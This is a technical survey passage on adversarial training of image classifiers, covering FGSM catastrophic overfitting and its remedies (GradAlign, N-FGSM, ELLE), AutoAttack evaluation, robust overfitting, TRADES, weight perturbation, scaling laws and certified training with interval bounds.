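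They argued instead that a random start makes perturbations shorter. For an image with d values, the root-mean-square Euclidean length after the step and clipping is

√d · √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)).

With ε = 8/255 and α = 1.25ε, the perturbation from a random start has a length of about 7.1/255 times √d, compared with 8/255 times √d for FGSM. The linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. If the shorter length explains the benefit of the random start, ordinary FGSM with a step of 7/255 should do equally well. With early stopping, robust accuracy was 45.4% for the 7/255 step, 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for a full FGSM step.

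De Jorge and colleagues later avoided the collapse with perturbations longer than FGSM's, so perturbation length cannot be the whole explanation. The curvature of the loss may not fully explain the collapse either. In *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, Sivashankar (2021) reports from experiments on a simple network that keeping the loss nearly linear may be enough to prevent the collapse but is not necessary.

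### Multi-step training can collapse too

Because PGD recomputes the gradient after each small step, it stops near the peak in the one-pixel example, and training then lowers the loss there. In a real image, the new gradients can also lead PGD to a different corner than FGSM would reach. PGD training still worked when Andriushchenko and Flammarion moved the perturbations to corners because the network could not simply fit one predictable corner per image.

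Training with a few large steps may not be enough to prevent collapse. On CIFAR-10, 2-step PGD training gave 48.4% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255, but at 16/255 the average over five runs was 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 14 points. At 16/255, each step was 8/255 long, the same as the single step that causes FGSM training to collapse. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, 2-step training gave 14.3% at 12/255, again with large differences between runs. De Jorge and colleagues also saw 2-step training collapse at large ε.

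Free training also collapsed, with 0.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. Ten-step training, which used steps of only 3.2/255, reached 33.2%.

### GradAlign

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed keeping the gradient's direction constant with a penalty called GradAlign. They trained on FGSM examples and added this term to the loss:

λ · (1 − cos(∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y))),

where η is a random perturbation within the allowed range and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They used λ = 0.2 at ε = 8/255 and λ = 2 at 16/255. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD with 10 random starts.

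| Training | Clean, ε = 8/255 | Robust, ε = 8/255 | Clean, ε = 16/255 | Robust, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.2% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, random start | 84.3% | 45.1% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.0% | 47.6% | 58.5% | 28.9% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 82.2% | 48.4% | 68.7% | 9.9% |
| PGD, 2 steps, with GradAlign | 81.2% | 47.8% | 61.4% | 29.8% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 81.9% | 50.0% | 60.3% | 33.2% |

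GradAlign prevented the collapse even at 32/255, although clean accuracy was only 23.1%. Other penalties on the gradient were less reliable. Penalising its length gave 46.7% robust accuracy at 8/255, but only 13.6% at 16/255, with large differences between runs. CURE, which penalises the change in the gradient between the clean image and the FGSM point, gave 47.3% at 8/255 and 25.4% at 16/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think GradAlign did better because it depends only on the gradient's direction.

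GradAlign's main drawback is its training time. Lowering the penalty requires differentiating the gradient itself, known as double backpropagation, which made training take about three times as long as with FGSM. By the K + 1 count, that is roughly as much computation as 5-step PGD. At 8/255, 2-step training was faster and slightly more robust, so GradAlign is worth considering only where faster methods collapse.

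The right value of λ also varies. When de Jorge and colleagues trained for longer on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, λ = 0.2 no longer prevented the collapse, and they had to raise it to 0.632. On a wider network, the published settings failed on CIFAR-100 between 6/255 and 12/255. They found no competitive setting for that network on SVHN at 6/255 and above; at each setting, some or all runs produced a network that gave nearly the same answer for every image.

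### N-FGSM

De Jorge and colleagues found a cheaper remedy in stronger noise. With a random start, clipping can undo much of the gradient step, and the more noise there is, the more of the step is lost. Their method, N-FGSM, treats the noisy image as a new training image and does not clip the perturbation around the clean one:

x′ = x + η, x_adv = x′ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x′, y)).

Each entry of η is uniform between −k and k, and by default k = 2ε and α = ε. A pixel value can therefore change by up to 3ε, or 24/255 when ε = 8/255. The method takes the same amount of compute as FGSM training.

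De Jorge and colleagues compared it with FGSM and GradAlign under AutoAttack, again using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| ε (out of 255) | FGSM | FGSM with GradAlign | N-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66.0% | 65.7% | 66.1% |
| 6 | 54.0% | 54.0% | 53.9% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 44.1% | 44.4% |
| 12 | 0.0% | 28.7% | 30.5% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 18.4% | 19.0% |

N-FGSM was about as robust as GradAlign or slightly better, with a third of the computation. At ε = 8/255, its clean accuracy was 80.4%, compared with 81.7% for GradAlign. It also avoided the collapse at ε = 24/255, although its clean accuracy there was only 40.2% and its robust accuracy under PGD only 15.3%.

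The noise has to be large enough for the gradient step. At ε = 8/255 with noise of size k = ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.7% accuracy under PGD, but a step of 1.5ε caused a collapse. The default settings also failed in a few cases. For example, the wider network needed k = 4ε on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255, and a smaller gradient step on SVHN at ε = 10/255 and 12/255.

Why noise works is unclear. De Jorge and colleagues found that N-FGSM keeps the loss smooth around the images, much as GradAlign does, but without a penalty for curvature. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, arrived at a similar method by simplifying GradAlign. They first compared the network's class scores at the two points instead of its gradients, which halved the training time and improved performance. They then removed the comparison and found that adding noise to the image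 was enough.

Results on ImageNet are inconsistent. At ε = 6/255, de Jorge and colleagues report that ordinary FGSM collapsed to 0.1% robust accuracy, while FGSM with a random start gave 16.5% and N-FGSM 17.1%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found the opposite, with 20.6% for ordinary FGSM and 0.1% with a random start. They lacked the resources to repeat their ImageNet runs, so chance may explain part of the difference.

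### ELLE and other penalties on curvature

A penalty can also measure curvature from the loss alone. Rocamora and colleagues (2024) did this with ELLE, short for Efficient Local Linearity Regularization. It picks two random points xₐ and x_b within the allowed range and a third point between them, x_c = (1 − t)xₐ + t·x_b, with t between 0 and 1. The penalty is

λ · (L(x_c) − (1 − t)L(xₐ) − t·L(x_b))².

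If the loss is linear, its value at x_c lies on the straight line between the other two values, and the penalty is zero. In the one-pixel example, the gain is 0 at both δ = 0 and δ = 8, but it is 8 at the midpoint δ = 4, so the squared difference is 64. ELLE needs the loss at three extra points but no gradient of a gradient, so it avoids the double backpropagation that makes GradAlign slow.

*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) penalises the error of the linear approximation at the perturbed image and also scales the step size. Interval bounds from certified training can also prevent the collapse.

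### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

Recent work looks for earlier signs of the collapse and for causes other than curvature. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, before the collapse, the attack step lowers the loss on a few training images instead of raising it. In the one-pixel example, this would happen if ε were 10, because FGSM would overshoot the peak and the gain would be 40 − 50 = −10. A penalty on these abnormal examples, called AAER, prevented the collapse with almost no extra computation.

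*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) examines features that help a network recognise more than one class, as wheels might for both cars and trucks. The network lost almost all of these features when it collapsed. The paper describes their disappearance as an underlying mechanism of the collapse, but the two happened together, so it could also be a consequence.

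*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone adds a trigger pattern to training images so that the network learns to respond to it. On this view, the FGSM perturbation becomes the trigger. This is consistent with label leaking, where a network identifies the correct class from the perturbation. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the collapse to a gradual change in the weights that does not show up in the training loss.

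These explanations are compatible with the one based on curvature. A network that detects FGSM perturbations has a low loss at the corners FGSM chooses, regardless of its loss elsewhere in the range.

### Reusing old adversarial examples

*SORA* (2026) links free training's reuse of the previous batch's perturbation to universal adversarial perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a network on many images. If such patterns exist, a perturbation made for one batch may already fool the network on the next. In Wong and colleagues' comparison, though, a random start worked slightly better than reusing the previous perturbation.

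Other methods keep the adversarial versions of each image from earlier epochs. *MemLoss* (Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2025) does this to stop networks from forgetting earlier attacks. In its two-dimensional example, training on one epoch's adversarial points moved the boundary between classes, so the network misclassified some points from the previous epoch.

MemLoss builds on TRADES, a training loss that combines the clean loss with a penalty for giving different outputs on the clean and adversarial images. It adds a similar penalty for the stored images from the last K epochs:

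sum over k of βₖ · KL(f(x) ‖ f(xₖ)) · (1 − p_y(xₖ)).

Here xₖ is the version of the image from epoch k, f gives the network's class probabilities, and KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The last factor gives more weight to stored images when the network assigns their correct class a low probability, and βₖ sets the weight of each epoch. Mahdi and colleagues report higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, while robustness remains strong.

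MemLoss does not reduce the computation needed for training, because it still runs PGD on every batch and the network also has to process the stored images. Keeping the images from K epochs takes K times as much storage as the training set.

### The remaining gap to ten steps

In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's comparison, 10-step training had 2.5 percentage points higher robust accuracy than GradAlign at ε = 8/255 and 4.4 points higher at 16/255. They measured robustness with PGD on 1,000 test images, so differences of about a point could be due to chance. De Jorge and colleagues also found that the gap between 10-step and one-step methods grew with ε.

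Under AutoAttack at 8/255, N-FGSM and GradAlign both reach about 44% to 45% accuracy on a ResNet-18. Pang and colleagues' 10-step training reached 48.5% on the same type of network, about 4 points more, but with different training settings. GradAlign's accuracy was 3.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. If Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 10-step network lost the same amount, it would be 2.5 points ahead of GradAlign. The best of these one-step methods are therefore probably 2.5 to 4 points behind 10-step training at this ε. By the K + 1 count, N-FGSM needs 2 pairs of passes per update, compared with 11 for 10-step training.

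Extra penalties may narrow the gap. De Jorge and colleagues combined N-FGSM with the penalty from GAT, another one-step method, and accuracy under PGD at 10/255 rose from 41.6% to 45.0%.

One-step training can also match the robust accuracy of 10-step training by giving up some clean accuracy. When de Jorge and colleagues trained with N-FGSM at 12/255 and tested at 8/255, accuracy under PGD was 50.2%, about the same as the 50.0% that Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured for 10-step training. Clean accuracy was 71.5%, compared with 81.9% for 10-step training.

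## 2018 to 2026: stronger tests, more data and larger models

After 2017, stronger attacks broke most defences against adversarial examples, but multi-step adversarial training remained effective and kept improving. Under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 attack steps has a robust accuracy of 44.0%. By 2024, a network trained with 10 steps had reached 73.7%. Most of this increase came from stopping training at the right time, adding training images and using larger networks, and little came from the three extra steps.

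### The 2018 audit

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. The designers claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the network, but offered no proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking caused by the defence's design. New attacks defeated six of these seven completely and the other partially.

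The seven defences hid their gradients in three ways, and each called for a different attack.

- Some passed the image through an operation with no useful gradient, such as rounding. The attacker runs this operation as usual in the forward pass but replaces it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass.
- Some changed the image or the network at random, which makes any single gradient unreliable. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
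- Some put the image through a long iterative computation first, so the gradient shrank to almost nothing or grew out of control. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables, for which the gradient is stable.

The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255), and the attacks did not contradict their original claims. The other defence trained on one-step attacks and on images made by attacking an earlier network. Its accuracy was only 15%, at about half that ε.

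Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a network is masking its gradients:

- one-step attacks do more damage than iterated ones;
- attacks without access to the weights do more damage than attacks with access;
- accuracy stays above zero even when the perturbation has no limit;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss;
- a larger ε does not make the attack more successful.

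Mądry and colleagues had already tested for all of these.

### How a PGD test can overstate robustness

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) attributes many of PGD's failures as a robustness test to its fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss.

With a fixed step size, PGD can keep jumping over a peak, as it did between 3 and 5 in the one-pixel example from the first section. Croce and Hein saw the same problem in real networks, where the loss levelled off after a few steps and even after 1,000 steps stayed below the best value they could find.

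Their alternative, Auto-PGD (APGD), adjusts the step size as it runs. It starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole allowed range. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then restarts from the best point so far. In the one-pixel example, halving the step to 1 at either 3 or 5 would take the attack straight to the peak.

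Cross-entropy can fail when the network is very confident. Let zᵢ be the network's score for class i and pᵢ the probability it computes from the scores. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + sum over i ≠ y of pᵢ∇zᵢ.

If the probability of the correct class, p_y, is almost 1, every term of the cross-entropy gradient is almost zero, and the computer may round the whole gradient to zero. Multiplying all the scores by 100 can cause this without changing any predictions. One CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's tests was 79.7% accurate under APGD with cross-entropy but only 40.2% under the full set of attacks.

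They therefore introduced a loss that depends on ratios of scores, the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − highest score of a wrong class) / (highest score − third-highest score).

For example, if the correct class scores 5 and the other two score 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all three scores by 100 leaves the loss at −0.5.

The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Over 43 networks, average robust accuracy under the most effective of the usual PGD variants was 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.5% with DLR. APGD lowered these averages to 54.0% and 48.5%.

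### AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings, so researchers do not have to tune it for each defence:

- APGD with cross-entropy;
- APGD with a version of DLR that aims at a particular wrong class, run once for each of nine classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, also run for nine classes;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's scores but no gradients, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

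The first three take 100 steps per run. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for 48 of them. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. It was much smaller for the adversarially trained networks in the table, all for CIFAR-10.

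| Training | Clean accuracy | Published robust accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| FGSM with a random start (Wong and colleagues) | 83.3% | 46.1% | 43.2% |
| Free training (Shafahi and colleagues) | 86.1% | 46.2% | 41.5% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.4% | 53.1% |
| PGD with early stopping | 85.3% | 58.0% | 53.4% |
| TRADES with extra unlabelled images | 89.7% | 62.5% | 59.5% |

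The TRADES row uses ε = 0.031, and the others use 8/255. The networks also differ in size, so the table does not isolate the effect of each training method. Shafahi and colleagues had found free training as robust to PGD as 7-step training, but under AutoAttack their network was 2.6 points less robust than Mądry and colleagues'.

Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network to 88.6%, while both versions of the gradient-based APGD attack lowered it only to 90.6%. This result fits the earlier evidence that the network's brightness thresholds mask its gradients.

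AutoAttack can still miss harmful perturbations, and Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, uses AutoAttack as its standard measure, which makes results from different groups easier to compare.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that training for longer can reduce an adversarially trained model's robust accuracy on test images. In ordinary training, test accuracy rarely gets worse, so researchers usually train for as long as they can. Rice and colleagues repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment for 200 epochs and lowered the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy under 10-step PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first reduction, then fell to 48.6% by the end. The loss on adversarial versions of the training images fell throughout.

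They saw the same decline, which they called robust overfitting, on all four datasets they tested.

| Dataset | ε | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Robust overfitting can leave a model with much higher robust accuracy on training images than on test images. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, discussed below, reports a ResNet-18 that ended training with a robust accuracy of 84% on training images and 43% on test images. In ordinary training, the gap between training and test accuracy is below 10 points.

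The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means saving copies of the network during training and keeping the one with the best robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues found that this made plain PGD training as robust as TRADES, which had seemed a substantial improvement over it. TRADES itself depended on early stopping. In their reproduction, its robust accuracy peaked at 55.9% and fell to 49.4% by the end of training. The AutoAttack results above support this finding, with 53.4% for early-stopped PGD training and 53.1% for TRADES.

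Rice and colleagues chose the best version using test images, which makes the results slightly too favourable. It is fairer to choose using separate held-out images, as Gowal and colleagues did when they compared step counts.

No other single remedy did better than early stopping. Lowering the learning rate more smoothly only made the decline in robust accuracy smoother, and the peak was lower. Penalising large weights, hiding parts of the images and blending pairs of images all reduced the overfitting to some degree. Adding unlabelled images could give a higher peak, but robust accuracy then varied widely from epoch to epoch.

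Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, proved that a network can fit its adversarial training images perfectly and still be robust on new ones if the classes are far enough apart, the data are good enough and ε is suitable. The proof constructs such networks directly, so it does not show that PGD training would find them.

### TRADES

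*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced TRADES by splitting a network's errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of clean images the network misclassifies. Boundary error is the share it classifies correctly but that lie close enough to the boundary between classes for an attack to push them across. For example, Mądry and colleagues' wide network was 87.3% accurate on clean images and 45.8% accurate under 20-step PGD. Its natural error was 12.7% and its boundary error was 41.5%, for a total error under attack of 54.2%.

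The TRADES loss has one term for each part:

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ)).

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second penalises the network if an allowed perturbation changes its class probabilities, whether or not its original prediction was correct. A larger β gives more weight to robustness and less to clean accuracy.

This changes both the attack and the weight update in the training loop. The attack maximizes the KL term instead of cross-entropy, so it does not use the label. It also can't start exactly at the clean image, because the KL term is at its minimum there, so its gradient is zero. The weight update uses both the clean image and its adversarial version, whereas Mądry and colleagues used only the adversarial one.

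The extra passes in TRADES add computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) counted the computation for one update with 10 attack steps, in units of one forward pass. The attack takes 21 units, including one pass on the clean image, and the weight update takes 6. Ordinary training takes 3, so TRADES needs 9 times as much computation, compared with about 7.7 times for plain 10-step PGD training.

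### Adversarial weight perturbation

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) links robust overfitting to how sharply the loss changes when the weights change. Suppose two networks, each with a single weight w, have losses of w² and 100w². Both losses are zero at w = 0, but moving the weight by 0.1 raises the first to 0.01 and the second to 1. During adversarial training, the loss became more sensitive to weight changes as the gap between training and test robustness grew.

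The remedy, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), attacks the weights as well as the images. If ρ(w) is the average loss on adversarial images for weights w, the objective is

min over w of max over v of ρ(w + v), with ‖vₗ‖ ≤ γ‖wₗ‖ for each layer l.

Here v is the change to the weights, and γ limits its size relative to the weights in each layer. One update works as follows.

1. Run PGD on the images as usual.
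2. Take one step on the weights in the direction that raises the loss on those adversarial images, which gives v.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the perturbed weights w + v.
4. Remove v and use this gradient to update the original weights w.

Step 2 adds one pair of passes to each update. With K = 10 attack steps, an update takes 12 pairs instead of K + 1 = 11, or 9% more.

A flat loss does not by itself ensure the highest test robustness. Of the methods in the paper's comparison, early stopping gave the flattest loss and the smallest gap between training and test robustness, but not the highest test robustness. It ended training when robust accuracy on the training images was only about 60%. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) found that AWP helps mainly by suppressing robust overfitting. When the weight perturbation was too large, even the best robust accuracy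 reached during training fell significantly.

### Extra and generated images

More training images address overfitting directly, and they do not need human labels. In robust self-training, an ordinary network first learns from the labelled images and assigns labels to the unlabelled ones. A second network then trains adversarially on both sets:

total loss = loss on labelled images + λ · loss on unlabelled images,

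where λ sets the weight of the unlabelled images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes out a version that uses the TRADES loss for both parts. In Croce and Hein's tests, the most robust CIFAR-10 network used extra unlabelled images. Its AutoAttack accuracy was 59.5%, about 6 points higher than that of early-stopped PGD training.

Gowal and colleagues' more controlled comparison of step counts also showed that extra images helped far more than going beyond 10 attack steps.

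The supply of real images that resemble CIFAR-10 is limited, so researchers began using generated ones. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image over several steps, work best for this purpose. By 2023, training sets contained as many as 50 million generated images. The best CIFAR-10 network that year had 267 million parameters and an AutoAttack accuracy of 70.7%. Changes to the network's design raised the record to 71.1%.

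### Scaling laws for adversarial training

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness depends on the number of parameters, the number of training images and their quality. They trained eight wide residual networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They used TRADES with 10 attack steps in every run, so they did not test the effect of the step count.

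They measured image quality by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images, where zero is a perfect match. They made seven datasets with FIDs from 35.5 down to 1.65 by varying the generator and its number of steps.

The compute for a training run, in floating-point operations (FLOPs), closely followed

FLOPs ≈ 7822 · N · D.

The usual estimate of a language model's training compute is 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. Adversarial training accounts for a factor of 9 in the difference. The rest arises because an image network applies each weight at many positions in the image, while a language model typically uses each weight once per token.

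For images of perfect quality, the fitted loss was

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48.

The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but slowly, because the exponents are small. Halving both terms takes about 18 times as many parameters and 20 times as many images, or more than 350 times the compute. The last term, 0.48, remains however large the network and dataset become, and it is larger when image quality is lower.

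The fit showed that the 2023 record network was too large for the amount of data it trained on. With the same compute, a network with 79 million parameters and more images reached 71.6%, about a percentage point higher than the record network, which has 267 million parameters. The best balance increases network size and the amount of data at roughly the same rate. Training a network half the optimal size to the same loss takes only about 10% more compute, and the smaller network takes less compute to run.

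Bartoldson and colleagues' best network had 366 million parameters. It trained on 500 million samples, counting repeats, and one in eight was a real CIFAR-10 image. Its accuracy was 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the time. By the formula above, training took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

### The predicted ceiling

To convert loss into accuracy under a 40-step attack, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line:

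accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L.

For a loss of 0.48, this gives a predicted ceiling of 89.8% for a network of unlimited size trained on unlimited perfect images. They estimate that matching human performance, at about 90%, would take around 10³⁰ FLOPs. That is roughly 700 million times the compute of their best run, and would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics cards of 2024.

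The ceiling is less certain than the fit to existing networks because it extrapolates far beyond them. An alternative formula in the same study has a remainder of 0.52, which would put the ceiling at about 87%. Both estimates assume perfect images. For a generator with an FID of 1.76, one of the best in the study, the two formulas give remainders of 0.55 and 0.56, which put the ceiling at about 84%. Better generators could therefore raise the limit, unlike more images from the same generator.

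### The human comparison

A ceiling below 100% could mean that some of the altered images no longer show their original class. To check this, three members of the research team classified the altered and unaltered versions of the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled the best network. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, also classified the altered versions.

On average, the human raters classified about 64% of the altered images correctly. If they also classified the 7,371 images on which the network withstood the attack correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%. On the same assumption, GPT-4's accuracy would be 85.3%.

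Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the right answer, or if one human did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the human raters chose the same wrong class as the network. Some of the altered images clearly showed a different animal. Excluding the invalid images raised the network's robust accuracy to 79.5% and human accuracy to 96.5%.

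The human figure of 90.5% is close to the predicted ceiling of 89.8%, but the match may be partly a coincidence. Only three people rated the images, all of them familiar with the dataset, and nobody tested the assumption about the other 7,371 images. The attack targeted the network, so the result does not measure how well people would do against perturbations designed to fool them. There is stronger evidence that ε = 8/255 is large enough to change what some CIFAR-10 images show, and no classifier should be expected to give those images their original labels.

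### Results in 2026

In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) still attribute the strongest widely adopted results to adversarial training and to purification, in which a generative model cleans the image before classification. They propose a network that uses neither method. It contains units that behave like coupled oscillators, and it first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another.

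Habibi and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 76.6% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. This is not directly comparable with 73.71%, because their network initialises its oscillators randomly and so requires a different version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over random draws. Earlier defences with random components also looked strong at first, but when Croce and Hein tested one with a published robust accuracy of 47.6%, they measured 9.9%. Habibi and colleagues ran several checks for gradient masking, but their result still needs to be tested with independent attacks designed for this kind of network.

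Robust accuracy has been much lower on ImageNet. The adversarially trained network that Croce and Hein tested classified 63.4% of clean images correctly but 27.6% under AutoAttack, even though the attack's ε was half that used for CIFAR-10.

### Limits that more steps do not remove

More attack steps search the allowed range more thoroughly, but they never produce a training image outside it. Athalye and colleagues noted that training only on perturbations bounded by the max norm gives limited robustness to other kinds.

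Even a perfect search of the perturbations allowed under one limit can leave some allowed under another untested. A common alternative for CIFAR-10 limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation to 0.5, for pixel values between 0 and 1. An attacker can then change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times as much as ε = 8/255 permits. Conversely, changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of 1.74, well over the limit of 0.5. A search within one ε also leaves larger perturbations untested, and the MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply just above 0.3.

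Multi-step training still lowers clean accuracy. Mahdi and colleagues suggest that the network may become too specialised in adversarial images. They describe a method, HAT, that tries to limit the drop in accuracy by removing unnecessarily wide margins between classes. More data and larger networks have made this drop much smaller. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 87.1% for Mądry and colleagues' network to 93.7% for Bartoldson and colleagues', but the best ordinary classifiers are close to 100%.

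## 2018 to 2026: certified training, from pure bounds to bounds combined with attacks

A failed attack does not prove that a network is robust, however many steps the attack takes. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with an MNIST image of an 8. PGD with 200 steps and 10 random starts found no perturbation within ε = 0.1 that made a small convolutional network misclassify the image, but an exhaustive search found one that made it answer 2. Certified training replaces the attack in the training loop with a calculation that covers every allowed perturbation at once. Early versions made networks much less accurate on clean images, so researchers later combined the calculation with attacks.

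### Lower and upper bounds on the worst-case loss

The loss under an attack is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The calculation in certified training gives an upper bound:

loss under an attack ≤ worst-case loss ≤ certified bound.

Pushing the upper bound down forces the worst-case loss down with it, which pushing the lower bound down does not.

The upper bound comes from the network's margins. For each wrong class i, the margin mᵢ is the score of the correct class minus the score of class i. The network is right when every margin is positive. In terms of the margins, cross-entropy is

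ln(1 + sum over i of exp(−mᵢ)),

which rises when any margin falls. Suppose a calculation shows that no allowed perturbation can bring mᵢ below some limit qᵢ. Putting qᵢ in place of mᵢ then gives a loss at least as high as the worst case. If every qᵢ is positive, the calculation has also proved that the network is robust on that image.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest way to find such limits. It computes a lower limit l and an upper limit u for every value in the network, starting from x − ε and x + ε at the pixels. An affine layer, such as a fully connected or convolutional one, computes Wx + b, where W holds the weights and b is a list of constants. IBP passes the midpoint c = (l + u)/2 and the radius r = (u − l)/2 of each interval through this layer:

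c′ = Wc + b, r′ = |W|r,

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. The new limits are c′ − r′ and c′ + r′. The output of a ReLU never falls when its input rises, so IBP applies the ReLU to each limit separately:

l′ = max(0, l), u′ = max(0, u).

The calculation takes about as much computation as two forward passes. It is differentiable, so training can adjust the weights to tighten the limits.

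A small example shows where IBP loses precision. Suppose a network has one input x, with |x| ≤ 1, and its margin is

1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

At least one of the two ReLUs is always zero, so the margin equals 1.5 − |x|. Its true minimum is 0.5, at x = 1 and x = −1, and the network is robust. IBP reaches a different answer:

1. The first layer computes x and −x. Both have midpoint 0 and radius 1, so both intervals run from −1 to 1.
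2. After the ReLUs, both intervals run from 0 to 1.
3. The last layer subtracts both values from 1.5. The midpoint is 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the radius is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the interval for the margin runs from −0.5 to 1.5.

The lower bound is −0.5, so IBP cannot prove that the network is robust. It bounds the two ReLUs separately and therefore allows both to output 1 at once, which no value of x produces.

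Attacks, unlike bounds, can underestimate the worst-case loss. A sign attack that starts at x = 0.2 and takes steps of 0.5 moves to 0.7 and then to the edge at 1, where it finds the true minimum. An attack that starts at exactly x = 0 never moves, because standard software gives a ReLU a slope of zero there, which makes the gradient zero. The table shows the loss each method would pass to the training program with only two classes.

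| Method | Lowest margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attack from x = 0 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| Attack from any other start | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| True worst case | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| IBP | −0.5 | 0.97 |

### Wong and Kolter's convex relaxation

More precise methods keep track of how the values in a network depend on each other. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, did this by enclosing the graph of each ReLU in a triangle. If the ReLU's input v lies between a negative l and a positive u, its output z satisfies

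z ≥ 0, z ≥ v, z ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

The last condition is the straight line between the ReLU's values at l and u. When l and u have the same sign, the ReLU is linear over the whole interval and needs no approximation.

In the example, the last condition gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these cancels x, so ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) ≤ 1. The margin is therefore at least 0.5, which is its true minimum.

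Finding the lowest margin under these conditions is a linear programme with about as many variables as the network has neurons, so solving it for every image and every wrong class would take far too long. Wong and Kolter instead used the dual problem, in which every permitted solution gives a valid lower limit on the margin. They showed that one backward pass through a slightly modified network produces such a solution. The method also needs l and u for every neuron, which it computes layer by layer in the same way.

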